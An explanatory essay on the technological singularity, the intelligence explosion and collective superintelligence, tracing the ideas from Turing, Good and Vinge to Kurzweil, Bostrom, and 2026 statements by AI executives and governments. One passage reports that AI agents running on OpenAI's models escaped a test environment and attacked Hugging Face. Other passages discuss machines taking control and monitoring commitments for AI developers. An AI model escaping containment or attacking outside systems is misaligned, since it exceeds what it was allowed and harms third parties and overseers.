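# Kurzweil's singularity, the intelligence explosion and collective superintelligence

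## What singularity, intelligence explosion and collective superintelligence mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Most versions of the idea involve superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers otherwise agree on little about the singularity, and they use the word for three quite different claims.

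The best-known account of the singularity comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), Kurzweil extends exponential trends from several high-tech fields and predicts a singularity before the middle of this century. Kurzweil pictures this as a merger of humans with their machines. He explains the trends by a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolutionary and technical processes speed up because each stage supplies tools for the next.

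The second claim is that if AI systems learn to do AI research, they can help build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. The third claim is that a superintelligence will consist of many lesser minds working together, whether people, programs or both. Such a system is usually called a collective superintelligence.

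Any one of these three ideas could be true while the other two are false. For instance, a collective superintelligence might take centuries to form, and an intelligence explosion might happen inside one company's data centres without people merging with machines.

### Three schools of singularity talk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was annoyed that these ideas were often mixed together, so he wrote a short taxonomy of them. He sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

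The school of accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, argues that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. It considers the recent past a poor guide because technological advances speed up later ones. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

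Yudkowsky calls the next school the event horizon and attributes it to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom he also credits with the word "singularity". On this view, human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version holds that the future will then be absolutely unpredictable, just as you couldn't predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level.

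The last school is the intelligence explosion, with which Yudkowsky associates Good and himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

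Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The forecaster then assumes that people can predict what smarter minds will do, which the event horizon school denies. The forecaster also assumes that minds running at the speed of transistors would improve chips no faster than human engineers did, which the explosion school denies.

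This seems right as far as it goes, but the strong event-horizon claim is weaker than the chess example suggests. A club player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can predict with confidence that Deep Blue will win. People could likewise forecast some outcomes of a superintelligence without knowing its particular choices, and not knowing those choices is even less of an obstacle to forecasting when such a system might appear. Yudkowsky was also a party to the dispute, and he writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". The schools in his scheme differ on how fast change will come and how much of it people can foresee. None of them is about what a superintelligence would consist of, so the scheme has no place for the collective claim.

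### Speed, quality and collective superintelligence

The usual vocabulary for that other subject comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is a whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a brain) running at ten thousand times biological speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, so the thesis estimate is plausible.

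A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however many of them try. For an example, *Are corporations superintelligent*, an explanatory article, imagines ten thousand average physicists collaborating to invent general relativity for the first time. They would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. (Nobody has run the experiment, obviously, so the example illustrates the concept and proves nothing about physicists.)

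The reference entry *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of the collective form as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom illustrates it with an imaginary planet that has our communications technology and a million times our population. If one in every ten billion people is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, the planet would have 700,000 such scientists at once.

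The phrase "any current cognitive system" sets a demanding standard because companies and governments are cognitive systems too. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual can do. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. A committee therefore does not qualify just by outperforming its members, nor does a team of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools) just by outscoring one agent working alone.

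Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, either. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit faster than one would. The guide lists three handicaps of the collective route: someone has to break the task into parts that can proceed in parallel, the members have to spend effort communicating, and no member gets any faster. It infers that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could do, at least as well. Human groups seem to have one advantage, because their members know different things and approach problems differently, but the guide argues that one fast system could adopt varied approaches in turn. That is plausible only if the system really can vary its approach and doesn't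 just repeat the same mistake faster.

### Four uses of "collective superintelligence"

Writers apply the phrase, or something close to it, to systems with very different members.

Collective superintelligence sometimes refers to networked humans, such as firms, scientific fields or whole societies, that become more capable through better communication and organisation. This doesn't require AI. Bostrom thinks such improvements might eventually produce a weak superintelligence, but will more probably just make people gradually better at solving problems.

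Merging humans with machines is a separate idea, closer to Kurzweil's vision. A brain implant on its own makes an individual faster or cleverer. It contributes to a collective only if it connects people to one another, and Bostrom doubts that a direct connection between brains would add much. Each brain represents concepts in its own pattern of neurons, so concepts have to be translated from one brain to another, and language already does this.

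A collective might also consist entirely of AI agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research, estimate how large one could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the compute (computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas) now available to one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. It is unclear whether a million copies of one program would have the variety of knowledge that helps human groups.

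Finally, there are mixed societies of people and agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect such a society, with eight billion humans and eventually trillions of agents.

Evidence about one of these systems transfers poorly to the others. For example, if teams of scientists outperform lone scientists, that is some reason to expect better-connected scientists to do better work, but very little reason to expect a thousand copies of a language model to outperform a single copy.

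### Exponential growth and faster kinds

A quantity grows exponentially when each doubling takes the same amount of time, however long that is, though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last.

| Growth | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to reach eight times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
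| Exponential | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Faster than exponential | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 3.5 years |

If the doubling time in the lower row keeps halving, the fourth doubling takes three months and the fifth about six weeks. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4. At the end of year four this quantity is infinite, while the exponential quantity has doubled twice. When a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a definite date, this is called a finite-time singularity.

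Faster-than-exponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, two-thirds of a year, half a year and so on, with the *n*th taking 2/*n* years. Growth accelerates for ever, but the total time, 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), has no upper limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. The two series are hard to tell apart early on. After three doublings, this one has taken 3.67 years and the one in the table 3.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. A few shortening doublings are therefore evidence that growth is accelerating, but very poor evidence for the date of a singularity. No real quantity reaches infinity, so a finite-time singularity is best read as a date by which the model must have stopped describing the world.

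Growth in outside inputs can also accelerate AI progress. A company that hires more researchers and buys more chips every year may see its AI improve faster and faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore single out self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capability grows at a rising rate with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

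### Disagreement over "intelligence explosion"

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues say it occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

AI progress can easily meet the first definition of an intelligence explosion without meeting the second. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace for three years, making a year's worth of advances about every five weeks, and then stalled, it would meet only the first. Almost anything that meets the second also meets the first, because a quantity that reaches infinity by a fixed date must at some point make years of progress in months. Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for weighing evidence, since people could observe years of progress in months but could never observe an infinite capability.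 The other sense also already has a name, "finite-time singularity".

Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in yet another sense, to mean the appearance of a new social unit of thinking, however quickly or slowly it happens. They count the emergence of human language as an earlier example.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has no single agreed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found that some writers use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in human history, while others require full automation or accelerating progress. The definition that assumes least is that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more, whether or not progress accelerates.

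"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People describe a takeoff by its speed and by how many actors share in it. *Superintelligence 6*, the next instalment of the reading guide, sets out Bostrom's formula, in which the speed equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). The guide notes that this is true by definition. A prediction of fast takeoff therefore needs further assumptions about how effort and difficulty will change.

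### Claims about rate and claims about composition

The intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast capability grows, while collective superintelligence is mostly a claim about what a superintelligence would consist of, so the two need different support.

A claim about accelerating capability needs a feedback loop and a condition under which the loop fails. In Chan and colleagues' version, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip technology, and those that need better chip production as well. These loops differ greatly in generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. A developer can train a new model in months, whereas a new chip factory takes years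 to build.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because improvements can get harder to find and a shortage of an input such as data can hold back progress. Researchers express part of the condition for an explosion as the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is λ (lambda) divided by β (beta). Lambda is how strongly research output responds to more researchers working at once, and it is below 1 when they duplicate or hinder one another's work. Beta is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the simplest fully automated model, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

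Bostrom's example of a crowded planet shows that what a system is made of doesn't determine whether its progress accelerates. With 700,000 Einsteins, the planet's science would move far faster than ours from the first day. But if the population stays the same size and discoveries get harder to make, the growth rate of its technology falls year after year. Progress would accelerate only if discoveries added researchers or made the existing ones better. A population of AI agents might meet this condition if the agents work on AI and their results yield more or better agents, which is why such a population appears in both kinds of claim. Agents that only prepare tax returns would not meet it, regardless of their number.

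Any claim is easier to assess when the reader knows what quantity it is about, what mechanism is supposed to change that quantity, and what observation would count against it.

"Progress" and "intelligence" each need a specified measure, because one measure can accelerate while another does not. For example, Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising its own algorithms but the wider economy does not accelerate. A definition also needs a mechanism, or it is only a label. Yudkowsky complains that an old definition of the singularity, as the time when technology develops fastest, has no premises, so nothing follows from it.

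If AI took over more and more of the research while the pace of improvement stayed flat or fell, that would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. Finding that large groups of agents do no better than a single strong system with the same compute would count against the claim that numbers and organisation make AI agents superintelligent.

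## How the idea arose and how futurists and critics have used it

The claims about speed and about many minds are both older than the word "singularity". The mathematician Alan Turing touched on both in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. He said that once machines could think at all, they would probably soon outstrip people, who should then expect them to take control at some stage. Their advantages were that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not suggest that they would redesign themselves. He took the idea of a takeover from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose people destroy their machines for fear of what the machines might evolve into.

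Turing's description of immortal machines that learn from conversation falls well short of an argument for an intelligence explosion, because such machines might still improve slowly. His remark about conversation is an early hint of the claim about collective superintelligence, though he did not develop it.

### From Ulam's obituary to Good's paper

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/*x* does at zero. The usual citation for the first use of the word about human history is Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

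The line is Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann, published a year after von Neumann's death, though people often quote it as von Neumann's own. Ulam does not make clear who in the conversation used the word "singularity", and the passage does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on von Neumann's forecasts. Von Neumann was mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War, but afterwards he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it didn't come. The obituary is good evidence that able mathematicians found the acceleration striking in the 1950s, but very little evidence about where it leads.

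I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, supplied a mechanism by arguing that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963 and appeared in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical surveys. The famous argument fills only a small part of the paper, and much of the rest is about how brains and machines might handle meaning.

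Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on when such a machine is built. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out that condition.

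### Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote fiction, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that history would reach a kind of singularity when people created intelligences greater than their own, and he compared it to the centre of a black hole. The comparison came partly from a problem in writing fiction. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept reaching what he later called "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than themselves.

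A decade later he developed the idea for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
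- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Most later argument has been about the computer that wakes up. But the essay that made the singularity well known also described a network that wakes up, with people among its members, which is effectively a collective superintelligence. Its close link between person and machine is the merger that Kurzweil would make famous. The idea of a planet-wide "global brain" is older than the essay.

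Vinge discussed these less familiar routes at length, grouping them under "intelligence amplification". He thought they were probably much easier than pure AI, because in humans the hardest problems in building a mind are already solved. He proposed office networks that would make a team more effective than its members, with the group regarded as a "combination organism". He also proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and guessed that the Internet might bring about the Singularity first.

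Vinge's evidence that the Internet could wake up was thin. He credited the "group mind" of USENET, an early network of discussion groups, with helping system administrators keep complex computers running. This shows that people solve practical problems faster when they can ask thousands of strangers, which is far from showing that a network can wake up. He also never explained how anyone would know if one had.

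The chess proposal has had a better test. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat either one alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. One game can't establish a general rule, but chess suggests that amplifying people can be a stage on the way to replacing them, which counts against treating the two as separate outcomes.

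Vinge also anticipated part of Bostrom's vocabulary. His "weak superhumanity" corresponds to speed superintelligence, and his "strong superhumanity" corresponds roughly to quality superintelligence. To show the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of very competent components, and he imagined entities that could copy and merge pieces of themselves. Even a single system of this kind would be hard to classify as one mind or many.

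Vinge was more careful about dates than his reputation suggests. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He died in 2024, before that period ended. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Designers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of their work, hardware would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines that never woke up. Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but the total computing power available to engineers kept growing. That growth gives his prediction some support, though hardware growth alone doesn't produce superhuman intelligence.

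Vinge's essay is also gloomier than much of what followed. He thought human extinction was possible. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he could not show this. One reviewer objected that people with amplified intelligence would form a sinister elite.

### The movement and its split

The Extropians were the first organised audience for these ideas. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, a lawyer who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 to promote a strongly optimistic form of transhumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians developed much of their thinking on an email list, where members debated the singularity with Vinge in September 1998.

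The surviving exchange, collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), suggests that the participants were not all believers. Hal Finney, a programmer, asked whether posthumans would really be beyond human understanding, as Vinge's black hole comparison implied. Robin Hanson, an economist, and a nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky joined in. More himself had doubts in the same period, arguing that even a superintelligence would have to work through firms, laws and habits, which change slowly.

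In 2000 Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first purpose was to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be moral. He gave up that assumption within a few years, and the institute began working on how to keep such a machine from doing great harm.

Kurzweil, meanwhile, reached a far larger public. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described a century in which people and machines gradually become hard to tell apart. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave his best-known dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, which he derived from trends in computing. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

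Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was so alarmed by a draft of Kurzweil's 1999 book that he wrote an essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), urging scientists to give up some lines of research. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to such dangers. He thought that people would manage the risks of AI largely by becoming part of it.

Kurzweil and the institute disagreed on this point. If people merge with their machines about as fast as the machines improve, AI systems never become a population separate from humanity, and the problem of controlling them mostly goes away. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve much too fast for people to keep up, and he saw no reason for a system with its own goals to wait for them. Brain implants need surgery, clinical trials and years of follow-up, while a developer can copy a better program onto thousands of machines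 in an afternoon. That seems a strong reason to expect AI to advance faster than implants, and Kurzweil needs some answer to it even if every one of his trend lines holds.

For a while the two sides took part in the same conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute held the first one at Stanford University in 2006, with help from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and ran the conference until 2012. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It sold courses on fast-moving technologies to executives and supported start-up companies, but it was never an accredited university. Its teaching dealt much more with business opportunities than with uncontrolled AI.

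The optimists at Singularity University bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute's name in 2012, and the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute early in 2013. After Bostrom's 2014 book, people who feared advanced AI mostly talked about "superintelligence", while "singularity" remained associated with Kurzweil.

### What executives and governments now mean by the words

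That division of labour no longer holds. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the older word in the title of a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote (Altman, 2025). He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far this was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from beyond which nothing returns. Altman borrowed the image from Vinge's tradition but kept little of its meaning. Vinge meant that nobody can see what lies on the far side, whereas Altman says we have already crossed over and things look fairly normal. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is a different and more testable claim. The blogger thezvi, who writes about AI, thanked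 Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* for setting out his views, but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite.

By July 2026 Altman had gone beyond talk of a takeoff, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, also declared that the singularity was under way.

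Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put the claim to Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed. Jackson said the singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The usual definition doesn't require such autonomy, since progress could become too fast to foresee even if every machine obeyed orders. But Jackson did name a condition for the singularity, whereas Altman's gradual version gives nobody a way to discover that it is false, because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, each new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

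Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered a somewhat better reason that October in a lecture to economists and bankers at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, wrote that the world was evidently in the early stages of the singularity and pointed to AI systems that were starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes by themselves. Independent scientists can check whether AI systems are doing such work. Confirming it would show that AI has become a capable researcher, but a further argument would be needed to link this to progress that people can no longer foresee or control.

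In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Musk responded on X, as quoted in the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026): "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice.

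Neither man's argument settled much. Proving one theorem, however great, is a single achievement in one field and falls well short of superintelligence. LeCun's examples concern physical skill, which the usual definition largely leaves out. The proof was also still unverified when Common Dreams published *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Wang used the word in something like Bostrom's sense, and the reporter explained that he did not mean it in Donald Trump's sense.

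The explanation was necessary because of an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump chose the name after a poll on X in which the alternatives included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*, a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. The same report says that the immigration agency ICE began asking suppliers for "SI-powered" surveillance technology, while researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories kept saying "AI" and then correcting themselves.

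The law firm behind Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains what the order does to the meaning. For now, "Super Intelligence" means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in federal statute. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so a program that suggests films is a Super Intelligence in the government's vocabulary. The order gave Trump's science adviser sixty days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. Over the Thanksgiving weekend Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon require the term as well. The commission had proposed no such rule, according to the Tamil newspaper report Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*

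On the day of the order, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* sets out its terms. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in outside auditors, and have a committee of its board read the results. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. They apply to the most advanced models companies are building now, whether or not any is superintelligent, so the Accord is not an official finding that superintelligence exists.

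"Singularity" is now used almost as loosely. In November, Fortune put the word in the headline of a feature, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), in which six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers discuss the biggest questions about AI in general. Someone who comes across either term in a speech or a statute can no longer tell from the term alone which claim, if any, is being made.

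### The singularity as religion and ideology

The oldest complaint about the singularity is that it resembles a religious faith. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character dismisses it as "the Rapture for nerds", referring to the belief of some evangelical Christians that Jesus will lift the faithful up to heaven near the end of the world. The joke spread, usually as "the rapture of the nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used that version as the title of a comic novel in 2012.

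Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued for the resemblance in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil and by the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel trapped in a corrupt order and expect a perfect new world to replace it, where they will live in purified bodies. In the technological version, the corrupt order is biological life, with its slow brains and certain death, and the purified body is a computer that runs a copy of the mind. Geraci did not mean "apocalyptic" as an insult. He also argued that these promises bring researchers prestige and public money, so researchers have a reason to keep making them.

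Kurzweil replied to this kind of charge in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he insisted that his view came from understanding the evidence and required no faith. The same chapter slightly undermines this claim by reproducing a conversation in which Bill Gates calls his optimism almost religious and Kurzweil answers that a new religion is needed.

More recent critics worry less about faith than about power. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements in question, published "The TESCREAL bundle" in 2024. The acronym stands for these views:

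| Term | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Using technology to overcome human biological limits |
| Extropianism | The optimistic, market-friendly transhumanism of More's circle |
| Singularitarianism | The belief that a singularity is coming and that people should work towards a good one |
| Cosmism | In its modern form, a programme of merging with machines and spreading through space |
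| Rationalism | The online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better |
| Effective altruism | A movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that these views share members, funders and origins, and that the origins include eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, these ideas motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence, and both the utopian promises and the warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI companies already cause, such as exploited workers and concentrated power. They also object on engineering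 grounds that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can specify the tests that would show it to be safe.

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, discusses similar themes in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, makes money for the people who promote it and promises an escape from death. Becker also disputes the ideology's claims on their merits. He argues, for example, that exponential trends in nature and industry always end, so decades of growth do not guarantee that a trend will continue for decades more.

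Defenders have mostly objected to grouping these movements together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, both left-wing transhumanists, complained in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory and ignores the socialist and feminist branches of futurism. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that it lumps together people who disagree sharply about AI. This objection seems right to me as far as prediction goes.

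Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, while Altman's company is trying to build it. The acronym covers both men, so a reader can infer little from it about what a person wants done.

The argument from ancestry is an even weaker guide to whether the idea is true. Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, yet his methods for analysing experiments still work. Ancestry may explain which futures a movement finds attractive and whom it overlooks, but whether AI research will accelerate depends on the research itself. Gebru and Torres are mainly making a moral and political case about who gains and who loses, which could be correct even if an intelligence explosion happens.

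### What a speaker's motives can show

It is reasonable to suspect the motives of Altman, Musk, Clark and Wang, because they all work for companies whose value depends on people believing that AI will be enormously powerful. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements read like "hustles" or "pitches", citing "The Gentle Singularity" as an example. Clark concedes that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps make it happen. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun runs a company developing a rival approach to AI.

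A commercial interest in announcing a takeoff makes the announcement weak evidence that one has started. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a takeoff has started. She also thinks the head of an AI company would announce it with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it were false, because the announcement is good for business either way. After hearing him, she should raise her estimate only to about 22%, so she needs other evidence. The numbers are invented, but any similar pair of probabilities gives a similar result. She can't reasonably lower her estimate unless she thinks he is more likely to make the announcement when it is false.

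The resemblance to religion calls for a similar adjustment. Prophets have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, which is a fair reason to start out doubtful about anyone who promises a transformed world by a given date. Wishful thinking is another. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and has written at length about his hope of living indefinitely, would be 97 in 2045, which is a good reason to examine how he arrived at that date. Wishful thinking is a weaker objection to the fearful version of the singularity, since few people wish for extinction, although the ancient texts Geraci discusses are also full of destruction.

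Still, a story that follows the pattern of an apocalypse can be partly true. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs destroying the world's great cities, after which the survivors set up a world government and live in peace and plenty. A critic at the time could have accurately pointed out that this plot resembled the Book of Revelation. Thirty-one years later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, though no world government followed.

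The critic would have been right about the story's shape but wrong about the bomb, and only a study of nuclear physics could have shown which part would come true. Kurzweil's books likewise combine a forecast about the price of computing with a promise of immortality. Anyone can check the forecast against actual prices, whatever hopes led him to make it.

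## Kurzweil's trend curves and the long record of growth

Kurzweil derives his dates from the history of technology, especially the falling price of computing. Other researchers have fitted similar curves to world population and the whole economy. The oldest of these curves reaches an infinite population on 13 November 2026, so it is a useful test of the method.

### The law and its milestones

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from evolution, in which each stage supplies tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He regards technology as a continuation of this process. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a fundamental change took only a century or two.

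Kurzweil adds a second feedback, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He gets this figure by counting the first decade at twice the 2000 pace, the next at four times and the last at 1,024 times, which applies to each whole decade a pace reached only at its end. If the pace instead rises smoothly through each decade, the total is about 14,800 years. A bigger problem is that neither number can be checked, because nobody has a unit for "a year of progress".

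The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, thinks the reasoning quickly becomes absurd. In the version he criticises, the twentieth century's progress equals twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. The same amount of progress then takes fourteen years, then seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the pace doubles every decade, the successive intervals are roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

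The 2005 book supports the law with fifteen lists of turning points in the history of life and technology. Kurzweil plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. He used lists from many people partly to answer the complaint that he had picked events to suit his argument.

Many lists can still share a bias. Suppose historians remember the recent past in more detail, and so choose events from 1,000 years ago, 500 years ago, 250 years ago and so on. The gap after each event is then half its age, and the plot is a straight line. Someone in the year 1000 who remembered history the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in their own lifetime.

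Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected many of these lists, drew the opposite conclusion. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to thirteen lists and preferred the S-shaped one, which implied that change was already at its fastest and would soon slow down. He also inferred that the universe was about halfway through its life. Data that can support that inference are probably too weak to settle whether progress will accelerate for another forty years.

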